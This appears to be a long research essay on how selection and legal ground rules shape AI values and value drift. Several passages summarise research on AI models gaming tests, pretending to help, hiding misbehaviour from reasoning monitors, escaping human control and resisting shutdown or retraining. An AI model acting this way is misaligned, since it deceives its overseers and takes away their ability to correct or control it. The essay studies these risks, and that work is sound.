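To target help, people need some way to judge AI systems, and they mostly use tests. Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models that multiply according to their test scores in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it does on the test and another for its true value to the world. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, even if there is no intention to deceive.

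In the simplest version, with no correlation between test score and true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rises from about 25 to 35 per cent. With perfect correlation, no beliefs are deceptive. Stronger selection makes the population settle sooner but hardly changes where it settles. When Eicher added mutation, which swaps beliefs at random between generations, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. Average true value was slightly negative, and a little lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

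A more alarming result comes from a version that draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplies 10 per cent of beliefs, about 32 per cent of the final population's beliefs count as deceptive. That count covers any belief that scores well and does harm, including some from the other clusters, so the figures don't show a threefold increase.

Accuracy matters in both models, but only Lo and Zhao find a threshold below which selection favours giving no help at all. This is because helping puts a lineage at a disadvantage in their model, and a weak reward doesn't make up for it. In Eicher's model, a valuable belief brings no added disadvantage, so even a weak correlation with the test does some good.

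Eicher also compared remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Gradually improving the evaluators reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Only combining both remedies with mutation increased true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores. However, Eicher simulated better evaluators by assuming that the correlation between score and value rose, so the simulation shows the effect of better evaluators but not how to get them.

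Even a test that never makes a mistake can spread an unwanted trait. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question had four options and a hint about which to pick. When the hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every hint, even on test questions where all the hints were wrong. When they were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two of three runs did. A hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, but following a more reliable one is an easier way to earn reward than doing the arithmetic.

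Hint-following is another correlated trait, like the accuracy that collapsed in the token market. Soubki and colleagues treat a model's possible answers as the population, so training becomes selection among answers. The Price equation predicted the final change in hint-following to within 0.016. A model trained without hints answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, so it was capable of doing the task.

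Training may also teach a model to attend to its grader, since working out what the grader wants earns high reward under almost any scoring rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes this hypothesis and tests it on four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. It cites earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that the model reasoned more about its grader as that run progressed.

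*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves a related result for systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing each receives. If that decision depends on real capability plus success at deceiving the evaluators, selection drives both to the highest levels the population can reach. The proof assumes that reproductive success has an upper limit, and that every system has some chance of producing an exact copy that will only ever copy itself, so that no advance is lost. It also assumes that capability and deception evolve separately. If skill at deception interfered with real capability, the population might not maximise both.

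Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks, because charm doesn't improve a system's score on them. He accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the task. The reward for arithmetic was also objective, yet some models learned to follow hints. There is also no objective test for kindness or being good company, so selecting systems only by benchmarks would do nothing in particular to preserve those qualities.

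### When heavier penalties backfire

As long as AI systems remain domesticated, people can also restrict the ones that behave badly. Lo and Zhao model a penalty that removes a fraction of the copies of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. A lineage can accept the penalty, help humans, pretend to help, or find a way to copy itself outside human control. In their example, evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time, real help costs 10 per cent of growth, pretence costs 15 and escape costs 20. Growth, as a fraction of what an unrestricted instance would achieve, is then:

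| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helping is the best strategy only for penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, a system does better by not helping and accepting the penalty. Above that range, it does better by pretending to help, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake but, by assumption, never catch the pretenders.

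The upper limit on useful penalties therefore comes from evaluators' errors, without which severe penalties would do no damage. If evaluators were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, real help would have the advantage under the same formulas even at the maximum penalty. The effort pretence takes relative to real help matters more. Looking helpful often takes less effort than being helpful, and if it took less than 10 per cent as much in this example, no penalty would give real help the advantage. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning eventually taught the model to hide it.

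### After control ends

Human control over AI could weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. Lo and Zhao suppose that people can restrict AI only if enough of them can still manage without it, and that keeping this ability reduces how many offspring they have. Selection among humans then favours independence in proportion to how often AI fails. If independence reduces a person's offspring by 30 per cent and a serious failure comes once in 20 human generations, the favoured level of independence is only about one-sixth. The model assumes that people who depend on AI leave no descendants after such a failure, so selection would favour even less independence if failures were milder.

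Once AI systems can multiply without human permission, penalties stop working and only the remaining rewards and repairs matter. Suppose people repair all systems alike, helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5 per cent, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If shocks are rare, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08. Good behaviour established under human control persists only if every less helpful variant has disappeared and no new ones arise.

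Training can also undo good conduct within a single agent. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent learns when to put conduct first by counting what people have rewarded. Later training that rewards only finished tasks adds to the count for putting tasks first. An agent with twice as much earlier experience takes twice as long to reverse, unless it forgets some of that experience. But it may begin to break rules well before its overall habit changes.

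If people still target their repairs after control ends, the decline can be much slower. Lo and Zhao simulated three such populations, each starting from a high level of help that penalties and rewards had established. Over the first human generation, which spanned 50 AI generations, the average level of help stayed at 87 per cent or more in all three, although selection ultimately favoured 48, 38 and 20 per cent. The populations typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to those levels. After one human generation, an inspector would find nearly all of the third population's activity helpful, even though its eventual level of 20 per cent was below the one-third that humans in that example needed to survive.

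## What each kind of ground rule does to selection

People who can no longer decide which AI systems multiply may still live under the same laws as those systems. Hanson thinks good law would protect these people better than shared values would. He compares humans living among far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it matters little whether the locals share their opinions. They need goods they can afford and a legal system that protects their savings.

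In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that humans could not expect to survive for long beside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson finds three possible reasons for this fear: we fear strangers, richer neighbours may outbid us, and somebody may attack or rob us. He considers the fear of strangers out of date, because trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common.

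Hanson grants that some groups should expect to become relatively poorer and be outbid. When cars replaced horses, people who strongly preferred working with horses fell behind economically, and most horses could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. But he thinks such groups can still survive. Interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings now and secure property later could support many descendants. He adds that different values can even help, since people who like sea views won't have to bid against rich neighbours who prefer mountains.

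That works for views but not for energy, which almost any aim requires. A fund run only for growth has no use for concert halls, but it will still bid for the land under them. *Superintelligence 18* also quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a much poorer retirement, with most humans as "idle rentiers" living on small savings or state subsidies. Anti-ageing medicines exist but are mostly too expensive for them. The reading group's notes describe this as unlikely for people who own some capital and can keep it. Even if Hanson is right about peace and survival, his argument does not show that people who care about music would keep much influence over how the world's resources are used.

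### Trade instead of predation

Rules also affect which kinds of agents spread. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares nature with an idealised market in which computer programs own money and computing time. The system makes theft as impossible for a program as faster-than-light travel is for a person.

In nature, animals take food by force, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour. Even trees waste resources on competition, by growing huge trunks to reach light that their neighbours would otherwise block. In a market without force, a program can get what another owns only by offering something the other prefers. Miller and Drexler therefore expected successful programs to be "productive and wary", making things that others will pay for and checking what they buy. Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, argues that such rules lead programs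 to compete to be good cooperators.

A simple example is a pair of computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. On each move, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Games averaged 200 moves. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

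In a game of exactly 200 moves, two TIT FOR TAT players score 600 each and two constant defectors score 200 each. When TIT FOR TAT plays a constant defector, the defector scores 204 and TIT FOR TAT scores 199. TIT FOR TAT therefore does better on average than constant defection once it makes up more than about a quarter of 1 per cent of the population. If games lasted only one move, it would always do worse. Whether a strategy spreads or dies out can therefore depend on whether players meet again. Contracts and trademarks can give strangers some of the security that acquaintances get from meeting repeatedly.

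But Miller and Drexler also point out that a program that simply gives goods away would steadily lose resources and influence, even in an ideal market. They wanted to build software that solves problems, so this didn't concern them, and they noted that nobody gets hurt when a program goes broke. The same loss matters a great deal for free concerts or the care of people who can't pay. A ban on force makes selection favour usefulness to paying customers over attack and defence, but it does not make selection favour generosity.

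Working with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technology, Miller later developed the case for voluntary exchange. In the session described in *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he looked for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. People often can't make these changes one step at a time, because whoever acts first may be cheated. Escrow, reputation and contracts let both sides act together. When someone asked how one person's situation affects another's, the reply was that Miller's diagrams leave out such effects on purpose.

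Those effects cause the drift. A deal between the thrifty fund and one of its suppliers makes both richer and takes nothing from the choir, but it reduces the choir's share of all wealth and, if land is scarce, raises the choir's rent. Everyone who takes part in a long series of such deals can gain from each one while the drift continues.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Today an AI system is somebody's property and can't own anything. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes violent conflict more likely once AI systems can pursue their own goals. An owner will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the owner's, and the system will expect this and resist. Each side then does best to disable the other quickly, although both would prefer peace. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much, because humans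 would gain by withdrawing it later and the system would know that.

Salib and Goldstein would instead allow AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them. A contract between humans and AI systems not to conquer each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a conquest, but courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Salib gave an example in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Daniel Filan, of a buyer who gains 5 by taking goods without paying. If a court reduces that gain to 2, less than an honest trade brings, the buyer pays and nobody has to sue. Each trade creates some value, and the prospect of many more trades makes war less attractive.

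War is also wasteful. Suppose it would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each would expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40 per cent. The split could still be very unequal if one side were stronger. If the AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning, humans could expect only 4 per cent from a war, and might have to accept a peace that gave them little more.

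Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI system that is short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so a system that is short of energy would do better to maintain its own servers. Salib and Goldstein think such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

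They accept that legal rights wouldn't restrain an AI system powerful enough to have nothing to fear or gain from humans. The argument is plausible for less powerful systems, but it concerns war. AI systems that can keep and reinvest what they earn become lineages in their own right, so these rights could create the peaceful competition in which values might erode.

### Where each rule acts

The earlier algebra gave a lineage's growth rate as its return minus its spending on things it values. A fuller version also includes what the various rules affect:

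$$g_i = r_i - c_i + s_i + u_i - \ell_i - t_i$$

All the terms are fractions of lineage i's wealth per period. As before, r is its return and c its spending on valued things that don't help it grow. The new terms are s, what it seizes from others minus what others seize from it; u, the unclaimed resources it acquires; ℓ, the damages it pays for harm; and t, its taxes minus any rebate.

| Ground rule | What it changes | What selection can still favour |
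|---|---|---|
| Secure property and contract | Makes s zero; raises r for agents that can trade | Thrift, skill, speed in claiming new resources |
| Liability for harm | Raises ℓ for agents that use harmful methods | Thrift; harm that no one can sue over |
| Advance allocation of unclaimed resources | Stops u from depending on speed | Thrift |
| Protected endowments | Set a minimum for what a lineage owns, but not for its share | Thrift in everything above the minimum |
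| Limits on copying | Limit r where growth comes from extra copies | Accumulation in other forms |
| Taxes with equal rebates | Make t higher for richer lineages | Having more claimants |

Most of these rules don't change the difference between c for the choir's lineage and c for its rival. They can make competition much less destructive without stopping the thriftier side from gaining share.

### Liability for harm

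Suppose one factory earns 12 per cent a period but causes its neighbours damage worth 3 per cent of its own wealth, while a cleaner one earns 10 per cent and causes none. Without liability, the dirty factory grows faster. If its owner must pay for the damage, its return falls to 9 per cent and the clean factory grows faster. Liability can therefore remove the disadvantage of having scruples, as long as the victims can sue.

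Those harmed by competition often can't claim compensation, because the law doesn't usually make a firm pay for outbidding a rival. A choir, for example, has no claim against a fund that raised its rent. If the cheapest workers are minds that suffer, they need a right to sue or someone who can sue for them. The right to sue that Salib and Goldstein propose would help some of these minds, but only against conduct the law already treats as wrongful.

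Salib and Goldstein also argue that liability can't deter an AI system that owns nothing and expects its owner to switch it off anyway. Property gives the system something to lose, but a rich lineage could then give its most dangerous work to a copy with no money, so courts would have to make the whole lineage pay. Salib and Goldstein want penalties for AI systems that break rules against increasing their own power to be based on how useful the violation was to the system, because the violation may not have harmed anyone yet. They warn that excessive penalties could make ordinary trade impossible.

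Making these judgements is much harder than preventing theft. Miller and Drexler observe that software can block theft with a simple local check, whereas an official who had to detect all fraud would need to understand every promise that any program could make. Miller and Drexler would therefore enforce trademarks and leave most other deception to wary customers. Customers have less reason to look for harm to third parties, so courts must be able to recognise that harm for liability to work.

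### Unclaimed resources and protected endowments

Dividing the oases in advance would end Hanson's race between the stars, but thriftier lineages would still slowly gain a larger share of wealth. In the earlier example, two lineages start with equal wealth and grow at 10 and 8 per cent, and the slower-growing one, which supports the choir, has 14 per cent of all wealth after 100 periods. Suppose the two then split equally a stock of unclaimed resources worth as much as everything they already own. The slower lineage's share jumps to 32 per cent, but falls back to 14 per cent after about 59 more periods.

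The method of division matters too. Dividing resources in proportion to wealth doesn't raise the slower lineage's share. If each mind receives an equal amount, lineages have a reason to make as many copies as possible before the count. Counting only the minds that existed on some earlier date could prevent this.

A protected endowment is property that its owners can't sell and creditors can't take. If the choir has 100 protected plots of land, it still has all 100 when its lineage owns only 1 per cent of the world. The protection prevents an absolute loss of land but not a relative loss of wealth. That may be enough for people who want good choirs to exist, or for Hanson's retirees.

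The protection becomes harder to defend as the land grows more valuable and other people want it more. In the earlier illustration, 100 plots would rent for 3.6 times the choir's budget after 100 periods and about 50 times its budget after 250. The choir itself may come to regret that it can't sell a few plots to pay for everything else. It would still have to pay its running costs, which may rise if energy becomes scarce.

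### Limits on copying

Without limits, people kept copying the digital bookkeepers until there were 10,000 and the wage had fallen to a dollar an hour, which is what each costs to run. By the same formula, a law that allowed only 2,500 would keep the wage at two dollars, and the bookkeeper that hums could easily afford to do so.

This assumes that the bookkeeper keeps its wages. An owner who takes the surplus can still save a cent by running a silent copy instead. A limit on copying allows unprofitable activities to continue, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will choose to continue them.

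A limit on copying also doesn't prevent a lineage from accumulating wealth in other forms, such as land or faster computers. If copies were the only possible investment, a 9 per cent limit on growth would leave the choir's lineage with 28 per cent of all wealth after 100 periods, compared with 14 per cent without a limit. The limit would stop the drift completely only if it were no higher than the choir lineage's growth rate of 8 per cent.

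Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, along with rights to privacy and to improve themselves. They point out that having a child takes people years of effort, while an AI system can multiply by copying and pasting. Copies that coordinate easily might also become strong enough to gain more from attacking humans than from trading with them. Shulman raised a similar concern about devoted groups of related emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, but thought such groups might also help solve global coordination problems. A strict limit on copying could therefore prevent some useful cooperation.

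### A levy with equal rebates

A tax can act on the advantage of thrift itself. Suppose that at the end of each period a government takes 2 per cent of each lineage's wealth and divides the money equally between the two. Both pay the same rate, but the richer one pays more and gets the same amount back. If x is the share of the choir's lineage, its share one period later is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.98\,\frac{1.08\,x}{1.10 - 0.02\,x} + 0.01$$

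The fraction is the share the slower lineage would have without the levy. The lineage keeps 98 per cent of this and receives half of the 2 per cent that the government collects. Its share settles at about 31 per cent, where the levy adds about 1.4 percentage points to its growth and takes about 0.6 from the faster lineage's, closing the 2-point gap between them. With a 5 per cent levy, the share would settle at about 42 per cent.

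The two lineages then grow at the same rate, and spending on valued things stays at about 0.6 per cent of total wealth instead of falling towards zero. The levy would give the same protection to a lineage that spent the same amount on bonfires, and it doesn't require anyone to support music.

However, the result depends on who receives the rebate. Suppose that the faster lineage divides itself into ten legally separate claimants. There are now eleven, and the choir's lineage gets one-eleventh of the money instead of half. Its share of all wealth becomes:

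| | Start | After 100 periods | After 250 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 50% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Levy, one claimant per lineage | 50% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| Levy, faster lineage has ten claimants | 50% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

If the faster lineage has ten claimants, the levy leaves the choir's lineage with a smaller share than it would have had without one for about the first 160 periods, because the choir's lineage pays in 2 per cent of its wealth and gets very little back. If the faster lineage has 100 claimants, the choir's lineage eventually falls to a share of about 0.5 per cent. It could restore its 31 per cent share by splitting into ten or 100 claimants too, but only until its rival split again.

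### Deciding who counts

Miller and Drexler describe a similar problem in a real program, EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb created and rated one another, and a higher rating brought a rule more computing time. One rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated as interesting. Miller and Drexler's remedy was to make programs pay for computing with money they couldn't create, so that programs that contributed nothing would eventually run out of money.

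Equal rebates weaken that discipline because they entitle each new claimant to money that someone else earned. Equal votes have the same effect. Miller and Drexler warn that if every computational object had a vote, people would immediately create vast numbers of otherwise useless objects. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if copying drives wages down to subsistence, the minds that need help will have "effectively insatiable" claims to welfare payments.

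The claims might also be morally strong. Shulman and Bostrom say that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy was scarce. A government couldn't dismiss every extra claimant as a trick, because some of them might be people in every sense that matters.

A rule could require anyone who makes a copy to support it. That would protect other taxpayers from supporting the copies, but the faster lineage would still collect ten rebates, since money given to a copy stays within the lineage. Treating a person and all their copies as one citizen unit would prevent that. But a reader quoted in *Superintelligence 18* suggested that members might count separately once they had become different enough. Someone would then have to decide how different is enough, and lineages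 that wanted more rebates would make copies that only just qualified.

A register of claimants that closed on a fixed date would be much harder to manipulate. Later generations, whether children or copies, would then have to share their ancestors' claims. That would disadvantage large families and new minds with no registered ancestor. Any version of the levy needs some rule about who can claim, and the table shows that this rule can matter more than the tax rate.

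### Whether the winners can rewrite the rules

Once the shares have settled at 31 and 69 per cent, the levy, after the rebate, costs the faster lineage only about 0.6 per cent of its wealth each period. But if that lineage could abolish the levy, it would eventually own nearly everything. It might try to do so through politics, by moving elsewhere or by force.

Salib and Goldstein point out that owning property doesn't have to bring political power. Foreign companies and resident non-citizens can make enforceable contracts in the United States, although non-citizens can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The comparison is reassuring if AI systems own a modest share of a society's wealth, but less useful if they own most of it, since even owners who can't vote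 may be able to buy influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from investing in political influence or weapons, a ban that would be easier to enforce before they become rich.

Moving elsewhere may be easier than changing the law. Miller and Drexler imagine programs choosing among many legal systems that users can copy and modify, so that the more attractive systems spread. They expect this to favour the legal scholar Richard Epstein's principle that a government may take property only if it returns benefits worth at least as much. The levy fails that test, because the faster lineage gets back only about 72 cents for each dollar it pays. That lineage would do better to move to a legal system without a levy, and the choir's lineage would then have its rebate funded only by its own payments. Competition between legal systems could therefore restart a drift that one of them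 had stopped.

To guard against force, Hanson recommends that humans and machines live intermingled and keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves. If machines rely on property law with one another, confiscating human property might endanger their own. This offers real but incomplete protection, because governments have often confiscated one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Hanson also wants the law to treat humans and machines as similarly as possible, which conflicts with denying AI systems the right to reproduce. A copying limit that applied to everyone would be formally equal but would hardly affect humans.

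Salib and Goldstein rely more on a balance of power. Even an unreliable way to shut down AI systems would make it riskier for those systems to attack. A device that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency would also raise the risk. They think using it might hurt AI systems badly while doing only modest damage to human life. They acknowledge that a powerful enough system would escape these threats.

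In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a book written with Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2024) considers why later generations would keep arrangements they didn't choose. They will if they expect to gain more by using the arrangements than by trying to overthrow them. This limits how large any levy can be, because a lineage that pays too much may prefer to risk a fight. The net payment in the example is small, so the limit may not be very restrictive, but the possible gain from abolishing the levy is large.

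Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to modify the "fitness function" of future intelligent life, that is, to change which traits help agents multiply. A levy with rebates does this on a small scale by reducing the advantage of thrift. But if only some places collect it, it protects the choir's share only among the lineages that stay in those places.

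## When a rule against drift becomes a chosen end

The levy with equal rebates protects choirs and bonfires alike, whereas a law that gave a tenth of all wealth to music would plainly make music a chosen end. Most measures against drift lie somewhere between the two. One way to sort them is to ask whether people can write a rule down and apply it without saying which outcomes or values are good. A rule with neutral wording can still fail if officials have to judge what is good when they apply it. Motives don't count in this test, because even a ban on theft has a purpose.

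The distinction behind this test comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (Hayek, 1968) uses the Greek word *nomos* for a rule of conduct that applies equally to everyone in the circumstances it describes, whatever its results in a particular case. Such rules settle which means people may use and leave them to choose their own purposes. A *thesis* is a rule that applies only to particular people or serves the ends of rulers, like the internal rules of an army. Hayek thought that strangers with no shared aims could form an organisation only by accepting somebody's ranking of ends. They could agree on rules of conduct without one, but they would give up the power to decide whom the resulting order would favour. That makes any rule against drift awkward, because its supporters want a particular result, which is for certain ways of life to keep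 their share of the world.

### A limit, a subsidy and a ban

A law could bar every lineage from increasing its number of copies by more than a fixed percentage each period. It would restrict a specific act, apply to everyone, and treat copies of bookkeepers and poets alike. Officials would have to decide how much a mind can change before it stops being a copy, which is difficult, but they could do it without deciding which minds are worth having.

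Choosing the number for a limit requires a judgement about ends, because the number determines which ways of life can keep up. If three lineages start with equal wealth and copies are the only investment, then without a limit one might grow at 10 per cent a period, a second that supports a choir at 8, and a third that builds cathedrals at 5. A limit of 8 per cent protects the choir's lineage from its thriftier rival, but after 100 periods the cathedral builders own only about 3 per cent of all wealth. Protecting them as well would take a limit of 5 per cent, and a lineage that spent more lavishly would need a lower one still.

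A speed limit also trades off saving time against saving lives, but few drivers feel that it imposes a way of life on them, because nearly all of them want both. The cathedral builders, by contrast, may not care at all about the growth that a looser limit allows. People who only want to keep wages above subsistence could probably agree on a loose limit more easily, but it would slow the drift without stopping it.

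The wording of a subsidy for choirs fails the test, because the law must list what it pays for. A more neutral law would refund half of what a lineage spends on anything except its own growth, and raise the money with a uniform tax on wealth. If the choir's lineage has a single rival that reinvests everything, as in the earlier example, the refund halves the gap between their growth rates. The choir's lineage then has about 29 per cent of all wealth after 100 periods, instead of 14 per cent.

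Only a full refund would close the gap. But lineages could then spend without limit at one another's expense, so lawmakers would have to specify which spending qualified. Even with a half refund, officials must separate spending from investment, which is difficult when something is partly both, such as a holiday that makes staff more productive. The neutral subsidy can therefore slow the drift, but to stop it lawmakers would have to choose among valued activities.

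Banning the creation of agents with locust-like values means openly condemning an aim. But this is a much narrower value judgment than subsidizing music, and people who disagree about music, religion and family life might all accept it. A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed much the same rule, which would allow every kind of value except those of locusts. Carlsmith thought this could work if locusts were the only serious problem, but said that people would first have to consider other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

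Applying the ban would be harder than agreeing on it. A fund that saves for a century to build an opera house behaves until then like one that will never stop saving, and Shulman's Eudaimonians race to claim resources as hard as the Locusts do until little is left. So inspectors would have to find out what an agent ultimately wants. Another member of the audience pointed out that the first such agents would probably be only partly locust-like. Nearly every agent wants some growth, so someone would have to decide how much desire for growth to allow. The ban would also miss a fund whose managers have ordinary tastes but follow instructions to reinvest everything.

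A rule about conduct would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could observe a breach without reading anyone's mind. For example, a law could forbid anyone to dismantle a star system for a tiny gain in speed. But that law would still depend on a view of what counts as waste, which locusts don't share.

Carlsmith finds such bans frightening, though he thinks some may be necessary. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also notes that people may want similar controls for other reasons, such as preventing anyone from creating minds that want others to suffer. A society that bans such minds has already judged one aim unacceptable, and a ban on locusts would add another.

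### Bostrom's remedy

Any of these measures could fail if lineages can move beyond its reach, as they could with the levy. Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would prevent that escape. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

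A singleton could change what succeeds in competition, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function. For instance, it could set taxes and subsidies everywhere so that supporting a choir no longer slowed a lineage's growth. Lineages would still compete, but the traits that spread would be those somebody had chosen to favour. A singleton could also prevent arms races and a wasteful race for the stars, which many independent powers might be unable to do.

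Bostrom counts as a singleton not only a dictatorship but also a democratic world republic, and even a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. A moral code could be a singleton too, if its followers treated one another better than outsiders and the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world.

Suppose such a code requires each lineage to spend 2 per cent of its wealth per period on the arts, and that preferential treatment from all its trading partners would be worth 5 per cent. If a fraction *q* of those partners follow the code, joining is worth 5*q* − 2 per cent. Once more than 40 per cent of them follow it, even a lineage with no interest in art gains by joining, provided that followers can detect pretenders. A rival code that required its followers to reinvest everything could spread in the same way, and more easily, because obeying it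 would cost a thrifty lineage nothing.

Another of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, because it only guarantees security or performs some other minimal government task. This is very close to a permissive rule framework. For property to stay secure everywhere, someone must be able to defeat every challenge to the rules and settle who owns which territory, unless a lasting balance of power achieves the same result. Those are roughly the powers that define a singleton. A permissive framework and a singleton therefore differ in degree, depending on how far the highest authority tries to steer. To go beyond guaranteeing security and reshape the fitness function, that authority must decide which traits should win instead of leaving this to competition.

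### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

The term "singleton" also covers more than world government, which Assadi lists first among three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. This would make a chosen future possible but not guaranteed, since the leaders might not use the power well, or might lose it. Even if a world government lasted a million years, that would be only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

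The second way is strong coordination among independent powers. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which solved its overfishing problem in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

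Future powers might secure their agreements with large deposits that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But better technology could make it easier to deceive as well as to commit. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest, whose winner wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but would accept an object with very little fissile material.

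The third way is a strong and lasting advantage of defence over attack, which would allow groups to ignore their competitors. The sea gave foragers on the Andaman Islands such an advantage until farmers had ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability must be at least

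$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defence})$$

where the probability for coordination assumes that there is no world government, and the one for defence assumes that there is neither government nor coordination. Assadi gives no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrations:

| | Middling view | Confident in defence | Confident in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
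| Chance of a world government | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of strong coordination without one | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of strong defence without either | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lower bound for an evolutionary future | 21% | 8% | 1% |

Someone equally confident in each safeguard would have to give each one more than a 63 per cent chance to bring the bound below 5 per cent. Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a specific set of very confident beliefs. The figures assume that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. If there were a 20 per cent chance of one of these happening first, the 21 per cent figure would fall to about 17 per cent.

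The weak point is the assumption that competition without these safeguards must lead to an unwanted result. Selection could be very slow, or the activities people value could bring enough competitive advantage to offset the resources they use. If the chance of an unwanted result were only 60 per cent when all three safeguards were missing, the middle estimate would fall from 21 per cent to about 13. The calculation also doesn't measure value erosion, since an evolutionary future could turn out well.

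A permissive framework could supply part of what Assadi has in mind. It could make coordination easier by enforcing contracts, so lineages that promised to support the arts could hold one another to the promise. But they couldn't bind a lineage that refused to sign, and that lineage would outgrow them. Alanya was different, because people without a licence couldn't fish there. The framework also couldn't include a world government that banned advantageous ways of life, because the framework would then no longer be permissive.

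The framework comes closest to supplying a defensive advantage. A ban on theft that everyone obeys protects the choir's hall as well as an ocean would. But defence can prevent an evolutionary future only if a group can ignore its competitors without giving up its influence over what happens next. Secure property doesn't guarantee this, because a choir that keeps its hall can still lose nearly all its share of the world's wealth.

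### The dangers of too much control

Carlsmith warns that people who want to restrain competition tend to imagine their favourite version of restraint, and may get something much worse. They could get a totalitarian state, or a world that stagnates because its rulers, like a guild or a monopoly, keep out anyone with a better idea. Even well-meaning rulers would need great foresight, since selection acts on firms, ideas and habits as well as on minds. They would also have to prevent harmful changes in values without stopping people from learning.

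Bostrom argues that a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its neighbours, loses people to them, and may eventually copy their institutions. A singleton that goes bad has no neighbours, and surveillance and mind control might then keep it stable for ever. Assadi quotes Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate and still survive, and that it's easier for rulers to avoid all change than to identify the changes that threaten them.

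AI could remove another check on rulers, who have always had to delegate work to people whose aims differed from their own. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, sufficiently advanced AI could do every task that an institution needs to survive. If its builders also aligned that AI with their intentions, a regime would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers and officials. The same technology could also preserve good institutions.

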